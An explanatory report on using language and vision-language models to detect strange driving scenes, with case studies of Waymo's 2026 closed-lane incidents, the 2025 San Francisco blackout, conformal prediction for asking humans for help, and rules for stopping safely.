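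The researchers built 69 short drives in the CARLA simulator, 49 of them with an anomaly. The anomalies included stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and out-of-place objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. They compared the monitor with Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty of an object detector.

| Detector | Pictures of stop signs detected | Traffic lights on trucks detected | Strange objects detected | False alarm rate, all drives |
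|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

SCOD did best on the traffic lights, probably because the object detector often failed to recognize the simulated Tesla Cybertruck carrying them. That scene was therefore unfamiliar in appearance as well as in meaning.

The 22% false alarm rate is per check, so at two checks a second there is a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, the rate was 46%. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers gave the language model correct descriptions from the simulator, it caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

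The scoring was generous to the monitor. A single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, but the researchers counted false alarms check by check. On the drives with anomalies, the monitor raised false alarms in 12% of the checks made when no anomaly was visible. If an anomaly stays in view for ten checks, random alarms at that rate would "detect" it with probability

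1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. Mahalanobis distance had a false alarm rate of 37% on the same drives and still caught fewer than half of the anomalies.

The language model was also nearly useless for finding ordinary perception errors. It caught 9% of the object detector's mistakes, with a false alarm rate of 42%, while SCOD caught 80%, with a false alarm rate of 46%. A car would need both kinds of monitor, because a language model has no way to detect errors in the description it receives.

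In another experiment, a robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that people considered confusing, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks, and 16% of those that people considered harmless. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object present, often for no visible reason. The model's alarms matched people's intuitions about what should confuse a robot, but those intuitions only partly match what confuses a particular robot.

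These tests used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model that is long out of date. The results are now mainly of historical interest, though later monitors still address the problem the tests exposed.

### A fast check and a slow answer

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers may take too long for a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports average delays of 3.1 seconds for one OpenAI model and 18.9 seconds for the more capable GPT-4, both accessed over a network. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 260 meters in 18.9 seconds. These measurements are now out of date, but the researchers' way of working around the delays is still useful.

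They split the monitor into two stages. The first stage uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the new embedding e with the stored embeddings eᵢ from earlier, uneventful trips:

s = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score s is therefore high when nothing in the car's past resembles the present scene. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the uneventful scenes fell below it. Object detection and embedding together took about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

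An alarm starts the second stage, in which a larger model reasons about whether the anomaly matters and which fallback, if any, the vehicle should use. A blank speed limit sign or an airplane overhead may be unusual but perhaps doesn't require an emergency stop. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer without reasoning first, those figures were 65% and 6%.

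The planner has to keep the fallbacks available until the answer arrives. At every moment, it computes the normal route and a separate trajectory to each place of safety. Once the first stage raises an alarm, the vehicle follows controls u that are the same for all the fallbacks i and j over the K time steps that the answer may take:

uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k), for k = 0, …, K

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 kilometers per hour, 35 meters from a trench, and the answer will take 1.5 seconds. The car can brake at 5 meters per second squared. If it holds its speed while it waits, it will be about 14 meters from the trench when the answer arrives, but will need 19 meters to stop. If it slows gently at 2 meters per second squared instead, it will have about 16 meters left and need only 12. The planner chooses to slow gently by itself, because holding speed would leave the car unable to stop before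 the trench.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the vehicle will reach the chosen place of safety within a fixed time. The proof assumes that at least one fallback is available at the start, that the vehicle moves as its model predicts, and that the language model's answer never takes longer than K steps. It does not cover whether the language model chose well. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the area the language model selected. A planner that did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of the flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was apparent succeeded in 15%.

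The researchers tried the first stage on the earlier CARLA scenes. They compared embeddings of text listing the objects in view with embeddings that a model called CLIP computed directly from the image.

| Method | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Correct list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, no stored examples from routes with anomalies | Image | 99% | 57% |
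| GPT-4V, reasoning before it answered | Image | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 40% | 13% |

A fast comparison with past trips did about as well as a much larger model that reasoned at length. On streets that were new to the system, more than half of the normal scenes set off the alarm (third row), because CLIP embeddings reflect both what a scene means and what it looks like. Any fleet that expands could face this problem. A list of objects avoids it by leaving out details such as the color of the buildings, but it can also leave out details that matter. If the list contains "person near the road" but doesn't mention a raised hand, the language model cannot work out that a worker is directing traffic.

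Even a 5% false alarm rate would start the slow stage about once every two seconds, assuming ten checks a second and independent errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest storing the slow stage's results so that the same harmless oddity doesn't trigger it again.

### Monitors of 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors often use vision-language models, which take images or video as input, so they don't need a separate list of objects. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran one with about seven billion parameters, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, as an observer beside the main driving software. They stored each parameter in only four bits and used a faster method of computation, which made checks about 50 times faster. Each check took about half a second, so the observer could make one or two a second.

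A half-second check is much faster than one that takes 18.9 seconds, but the wait between checks adds to the delay. If something changes just after a check begins and the next one starts a second later, the alarm comes about 1.5 seconds after the change. In that time, a car going 65 miles per hour travels 44 meters. Compression can also make the observer miss anomalies. With a different four-bit format, called NF4, its reported detection rate fell to just 10.6%. A model that worked well in the laboratory therefore needs to be tested again after engineers compress it to fit in a car.

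*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the two-stage design to ships. Its system uses the same comparison with stored embeddings and raises an alarm when the highest cosine similarity falls below 0.7625. The alarm triggers a fallback maneuver that keeps the vessel safe until a person takes control. In a small test, the check detected every anomaly with a false alarm rate of about 4%, but the anomalies were hazards edited into ordinary photographs. The full system, including a vision-language model on remote servers, completed one cycle every one to two seconds, which may be fast enough for a ship but is slow for a car in traffic.

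A car may handle a strange scene correctly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that judges what the car does. A vision-language model first receives video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the scene requires, such as stopping. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual motion. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard, so stopping for it is an error.

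The team tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips. The published rates imply that the car acted wrongly in 110 of them and correctly in 125.

| Method | Wrong actions detected | Correct actions flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage: judge the whole video at once | 59 of 110 (53.6%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) | 74.5% |
| Two stages: predict the right action, then compare | 85 of 110 (77.3%) | 15 of 125 (12.0%) | 83.0% |

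Predicting the right action before the outcome is visible helped the monitor catch 26 more errors, but it also raised six more false alarms. The results look worse than the 95% and 5% of the Mistral embeddings in 2024, but this task is harder because in the earlier test every anomaly called for intervention and the monitor received a correct list of objects.

Nearly half of the clips contained an error, far more than would be the case for any usable car. If only 1 clip in 10,000 contained one, about 1 alarm in 1,550 would be genuine at the same detection and false-alarm rates. An action-based monitor also can't raise an alarm until the car has begun to act. It might limit the damage after a car has steered between two cones, but it would not necessarily keep the car out of the closed lane.

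### Waymo and the closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly mishandled freeway closures that most drivers would understand. The company reported the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

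Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8 and filed it on June 17. Waymo told Quartz (2026) in a statement that it had "identified an area of improvement" in how its cars performed around freeway construction. A robotaxi recall usually means new software rather than a trip to a dealer. A separate recall in May concerned flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that came upon an impassable stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on April 20.

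The amended filing of July 2, also published by NHTSA, describes the remedy. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when the car detected that it "may be in a construction zone", so the car responded even when its interpretation of the scene was uncertain. Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

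The problem continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the best known to November 5, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

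The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass a traffic break, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. Hogan explains that police create a traffic break by weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass and crews farther ahead have time to clear debris or a crash.

The traffic break is a semantic anomaly to a human observer. Police cars, flashing lights and lane changes are all common on a freeway, but together they suspend the normal rules about overtaking. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but still stayed behind the police car. A closed lane is a less clear case, because construction zones are common enough for engineers to plan for them, and Waymo had already done so.

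On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite corrective actions taken after the events of May 18. The order became public on November 17. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

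Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). After the pause, Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo is still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and in the meantime its driverless cars stay off freeways.

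The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update by November 6. A monitor that considers one image at a time is weak in such cases because the image may show an ordinary intersection while the officer is hidden. Only a system that keeps track of the last few seconds can account for the officer's instruction, which still applies.

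### What the public record reveals about warnings

A monitor for strange scenes is supposed to notice when the car's interpretation is unreliable. The public record does not show whether Waymo's cars noticed this. Neither version of the June filing states whether any of the 13 cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area marked its interpretation as doubtful or requested remote assistance before it entered a closed area. News accounts of the November incidents do not settle the question either, since they describe how the cars moved and how the police responded.

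In its filing, Waymo attributes the defect to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. A monitor for strange scenes might have helped a car that failed to recognize the zone. It might not have helped a car that recognized the zone but entered it to avoid something its software treated as worse, because the fault was then in how the software ranked dangers. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognize the signs, but the "and/or" makes it impossible to tell how many of the seven Bay Area cars failed in each way.

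The additional remote assistance could also mean either that cars had asked for help and received too little, or that they had never asked.

### How a fleet can crash rarely and still misread rare scenes

Waymo said that the November incidents in closed freeway lanes involved no collisions or injuries. Potter reports that Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company as saying it had restricted freeway trips elsewhere to "evaluate our performance." Waymo also reports that, over the miles its cars have driven with no human at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers.

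Hogan accepts that the cars drive very well in normal conditions and are good at not hitting things. But he argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people improvise order by waving, nodding or following a police car, and that the software handles this poorly. NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier update stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, and two federal agencies are investigating a January collision in which a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica.

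Both Waymo's figures and Hogan's criticism can be correct, because a crash rate is an average over all miles and strange situations make up few of them. Let f be the share of miles with a strange situation, and let r_ordinary and r_strange be the crash rates on the two kinds of miles. The overall rate is

R = (1 − f) × r_ordinary + f × r_strange

Suppose that human drivers average one injury crash per million miles and that 1 mile in 10,000 is strange. A robotaxi has 0.17 crashes per million ordinary miles and 100 per million strange ones. Its overall rate is then

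0.9999 × 0.17 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.18

This imaginary robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though its crash rate in strange situations is 100 times the human average. Every number except the 82% is invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are that dangerous in such situations. The example only shows that a car can have an excellent average and still perform very poorly on rare miles. A company's average could also worsen without any change in its software if it expanded into places where strange situations were more common.

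Most misread scenes don't end in a crash, so they don't appear in crash statistics. A closed lane may be empty when a robotaxi enters it, and on Interstate 280 an officer kept the car from getting past. The 11 incidents in closed lanes from October 1 to November 9 caused no collisions. With so few incidents, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 24% on the chance of a collision per incident. The limit is higher if incidents involving cars that entered the same closure aren't independent.

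The incidents don't prove that the cars are generally bad at recognizing closed lanes, either. Eleven errors would be a poor result out of 50 closures but a very good one out of 50,000. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, so a fair comparison would need their error rate too. But an error in shared software, unlike a human driver's error, can recur in every car that meets the same scene, so a construction crew can face several cars in succession. Seven Waymos made the same kind of mistake on May 18, and three did so near Burlingame on November 5.

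## Deciding when to ask and what to do while waiting

When a detector raises a warning, the car has to decide whether to ask a human supervisor for help. The supervisor's advice may prevent an error, but asking takes up the supervisor's attention and can delay the passenger and the traffic behind the car. The decision depends on how much better the supervisor's answer is likely to be than the car's own, how bad an error would be and how long the answer will take.

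### When a question is worth the wait

Let p_car be the probability that the car makes an error if it acts on its own judgment, p_human the probability that it makes one after a human has advised it, and C the average cost of an error. Asking has a fixed cost k, for the supervisor's attention, and a cost of delay, d for each of the t seconds the car has to wait. The expected cost of acting alone is p_car × C. The expected cost of asking is p_human × C + k + d × t. Asking is therefore the better choice when

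(p_car − p_human) × C > k + d × t

Suppose that the robotaxi at the roadworks would misread the worker's gesture 5% of the time, and that a remote assistant would misread it 1% of the time. If an error costs $1,000 on average, the assistant's advice is worth 0.04 × $1,000 = $40. Asking costs $1 for the assistant's attention, plus $0.50 for each second of delay to the passenger and other drivers combined. The car should therefore ask if the answer will take less than 78 seconds, and rely on its own judgment if it will take longer. For example, asking costs $6 if the answer takes 10 seconds and $61 if it takes two minutes.

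The longest wait worth accepting varies widely with the situation. All the values in this table are assumed, and the $1 and $0.50 are the same as before.

| Situation | Car's error rate | Human's error rate | Cost of an error | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's gesture in slow traffic | 5% | 1% | $1,000 | 78 seconds |
| Traffic signal with no power | 0.2% | 0.1% | $5,000 | 8 seconds |
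| Worker's gesture beside an occupied trench | 5% | 1% | $100,000 | More than 2 hours |

In practice, p_car is hardest to estimate in the scenes that prompt the car to ask for help. A detector's score may rank scenes by how unfamiliar they are without giving the chance of an error in any of them. The harm from delay also depends on where the car waits, since a car in an intersection can delay an ambulance, while one at the curb delays only its passenger.

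A car can avoid much of the delay by asking early, while it is still approaching the problem, because it may not have to stop for the answer. In a letter that the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) published, Waymo explained that its cars may request advice even when they could confidently proceed. The car keeps driving while it waits, and in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before an agent answers.

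### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The cost rule needs error probabilities, and a neural network's confidence scores are a poor substitute. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can use these scores without assuming they are accurate probabilities. It takes past cases with known answers, measures how low the right answer's score tends to fall, and uses that to set a threshold.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that uses the method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.

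To calibrate the system, the researchers collect N scenarios and label the correct option in each. For scenario xᵢ with correct option yᵢ, they compute

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where f is the model's confidence in that option. A high κ means that the model gave the right answer little confidence. If the user will tolerate an error rate of ε, the system sorts the N values and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this value q. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a human to choose.

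With 19 calibration scenarios and a tolerated error rate of 10%, q is the 18th smallest value, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that value is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 25%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the model gives them 85% and 8%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of falling in the lowest 18, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those the robot keeps. The threshold gives this 90% chance regardless of how good the language model is.

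A worse model leads to more questions rather than more wrong plans. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the options labeled D and E, the system still reached its target of 85% correct plans. But it needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the usual model.

| Experiment with a real robot | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Correct plan with no help |
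|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials | 41% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 62% |

KnowNo came close to its target for correct plans both times, though it needed a lot of help. A simpler rule, which adds options until their total confidence passes a set level, had to ask for help in 81% of the kitchen trials to produce equally good plans. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures, and it assumes that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects and that the human answers correctly.

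In the sorting task, each of the robot's actions changes what it faces next, so Ren and colleagues treated each whole task as one calibration case and scored it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The promised success rate then applies to complete tasks. A car would need a similar method, since its decision at one intersection affects the traffic it meets at the next.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks for help. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in 13% of trials, and the robot acted without help in 33%. If every wrong plan came from a trial without help, about 39% of the robot's unaided decisions would have been wrong. The true figure may be much lower, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out a figure this high.

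Conformal prediction also ignores how harmful an error or a delay would be. It counts hitting a cone and driving into a trench as one error each, and its threshold stays the same whether the human answers in five seconds or ten minutes. A car could use it to judge which options are plausible, but would still need the rule that weighs errors against delays to decide whether to wait.

### When the calibration data no longer apply

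The argument about ranks fails when the new scenario comes from different conditions than the calibration data. Suppose a company calibrates a car for an error rate of at most 5%, and the car is wrong in 4% of ordinary scenes and all strange ones. If 1% of the calibration scenes are strange, the overall error rate is just under 5%. If a storm or a blackout makes half of all scenes strange, the error rate rises to 52%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only covers conditions like those in the calibration data.

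The change can also make the car ask too often. If the model's confidence drops in every scene, more options may pass the threshold, or none may stand out, and the car keeps asking for help. Conformal prediction limits the error rate but not the number of questions. The company could recalibrate with labeled scenes from the new conditions, but it has few or none in the first hour of a blackout.

### Robots that ask different kinds of questions

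KnowNo assumes that the robot can execute any plan it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then scores the descriptions and "none of the above", and conformal prediction removes the unlikely options.

If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a demonstration, because none of the movements it came up with is suitable. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over methods that did not calibrate the model. Similarly, a car could ask which of two paths to take, or report that it has no usable path, in which case someone may need to come and move it.

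Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a predictor to estimate how far a robot's intended action is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for an expert's action when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers tried each candidate on a set of complete tasks and counted the failures. They discarded candidates that had not shown a low enough failure rate, then picked the remaining one that led to the fewest requests.

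The test for a low failure rate is strict. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 10%, and the researchers run 50 tasks with each of ten thresholds. To keep the total risk of approving a bad threshold below 10%, they can allow a risk of at most 1% for each one. If a threshold's true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 50 tasks would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance of at most one would be 3.4%. So only a threshold with no failures would qualify.

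In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot without help, and it met the user's target in most settings. However, it minimizes the number of requests rather than the time spent waiting for answers, and its guarantee depends on later tasks resembling the calibration tasks.

### The San Francisco blackout

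On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Fortune reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars could recognize dark signals and treat them as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and it waited until someone handled the request. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and the checks had worked during smaller outages.

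For the first few hours, Waymo saw no notable problems at the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

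*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

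Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., perhaps because the cars were still on the streets and many still had to cross intersections with dark signals. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42 incidents, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. City staff were busy with the emergency, so the real numbers are probably higher.

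Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The cars had recognized most of the signals correctly, which supports his main point. But the system was also designed to make cars wait for an answer. Even if getting confirmation justifies an eight-second wait, it may not justify waiting several minutes in the middle of an intersection.

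Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologized and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first.

A car that knows about a power outage may not need to ask whether a traffic signal is dark. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 10,000 has no power, and that the software fails to see the light of 1 working signal in 10,000. When a signal looks dark, there is only about a 50% chance that it really is, so asking makes sense. In a region where half the signals have lost power, the chance rises to 99.99%. The car then doesn't need to ask, although it must still find a safe moment to cross.

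This remedy applies only to blackouts. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Later that month, ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies.

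### Why a shared cause overwhelms a shared staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, as of February 17, 2026. Waymo and six other companies declined to disclose how often their cars receive remote help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The other numbers in the following example are therefore assumed, and the example does not reconstruct the blackout.

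Suppose that all 3,000 cars are in service, that each car asks for help after every hour of driving, and that each request takes an agent one minute to answer. Any agent can answer any car, and each car stands still until it gets its answer. The fleet then makes about 49 requests a minute, and 70 agents can answer up to 70. If the requests are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 requests have to wait for a free agent.

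Now a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each of them asks for help once every ten minutes of driving. The other 2,200 continue as before.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute if no car had to queue | 49 | 109 |
| Requests per minute that 70 agents can answer | 70 | 70 |
| Average wait for a free agent, once the queue is stable | Almost none | Nearly 10 minutes |

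The queue stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. By then, about 370 of the 800 cars in the blackout are in the queue at any moment. If the agents answer requests in order of arrival, cars in cities with normal power also wait nearly ten minutes.

On an ordinary day, spare capacity covers chance spikes in requests for help. When cars ask independently, the number of requests in any minute usually stays within about 14 of the average, and a brief excess soon clears. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once, and a plan based on average demand doesn't account for that, however carefully the company measures the average.

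The example assumes that each request takes a minute, while Waymo reports that a typical exchange takes "seconds". With faster answers, a larger surge would be needed to produce the same queue. On the other hand, the example lets any agent handle any request, while Waymo's agents handle only the types they are certified to handle.

In the example, the company could prevent the queue by having about 40 more agents ready, plus some extra to cover random variation in demand. It could also reduce the number of questions. If better context let the 800 cars resolve two out of three questions themselves, total demand would drop to 62 requests a minute and the average wait to a few seconds. A small reduction in questions helps much more when the agents are near their limit than on a quiet day.

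For the same reason, a car that accounts only for its own delay will ask too often in a crisis. Its request also lengthens the wait for every car that joins the queue later. The penalty for asking, k in the rule above, should therefore rise as the queue grows.

The order in which a company answers requests also matters. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might need to free particular cars first. Soon after the blackout, Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo has confirmed a backlog but has not published enough detail to test Smith's suspicion.

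### Continue, slow down, stop or pull over

While a request is open, the car still has to do something.

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | No delay, and a closer view may answer the question | The car may reach the hazard before the answer arrives |
| Slow down | More time for an answer | Drivers behind may not expect it, and it gains only seconds |
| Stop in the lane | The car gets no closer to the hazard | Another vehicle may hit it, and it can block traffic |
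| Pull over | The lane stays clear | The car needs free space and must make another maneuver in a scene it may have misread |

Slowing down early is often a good compromise. A car 100 meters from the roadworks reaches them in about 7 seconds at 50 kilometers per hour, but in 18 seconds at 20 kilometers per hour. The extra 11 seconds may be enough for an answer that normally takes "a matter of seconds", as Waymo puts it. That extra time won't help if the answer takes ten minutes, so the car also needs a deadline for choosing a fallback. The deadline should come while the car can still reach a good place to stop, such as the curb before an intersection.

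*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that caused trouble by stopping. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

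These reports come from news stories, hearings and public records, so they can't show how often a stop does harm or how many crashes stopping has prevented. But they do show that a stop can endanger people far from the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. A planner that accounts only for collision risk leaves out this danger.

Moving after a stop can also be dangerous. Tandon and colleagues list a case in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. Before a car pulls over, it has to check what is around and underneath it.

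### Getting into a minimal risk condition, and out again

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, and pausing for an answer does not necessarily achieve one. Smith says that if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it should arguably count as Level 3 instead. Smith has urged SAE International to set a minimum standard for what qualifies as a minimal risk condition.

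Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might begin a minimal risk maneuver. Some are failures or obstacles within the operational design domain (ODD), such as a crash, a hardware fault, a lost radio connection, sudden fog or roadworks with special signals. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of its ODD, for example because its sensors no longer provide reliable information. The rest are events the designers did not expect or plan for, including strange behavior by the people inside.

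The reason for the stop affects whether the car should move again. If a fault has stopped the car in a highway lane, a remote operator should check whether it can still reach the shoulder. But the car might swerve into the next lane, or the connection might fail halfway and leave it in a worse place. A car that stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain may work perfectly once the rain ends, but merging from a standstill into fast traffic could still be riskier than staying put. Traffic on a city street is slower, so the operator usually has more time to decide.

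Kröger and Brettin found that regulations describe how to enter a minimal risk condition in far more detail than how to leave one. European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave this condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes its trip. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a maneuver that the car proposes or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car can't move away by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move it. None of these rules explains in detail what to do with a car that has only partly recovered.

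Kröger and Brettin studied such decisions by drawing up trees of yes-or-no questions for five of the reasons, in two sessions with up to eight experts. That is too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they found cases in which the car would have kept driving when it should not have, and others in which the operator had to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at unacceptable risk.

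They suggest limiting a car's ODD to places where it can stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive elsewhere. Their analysis covers private cars. They note that a fleet poses a further problem, because a shoulder with room for one stopped car may not have room for many.

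## Putting the question to a remote supervisor

A car that asks for help has to describe its problem to a remote supervisor, who knows only what the car's sensors and messages convey. A poorly worded question can lead even a competent supervisor to the wrong answer.

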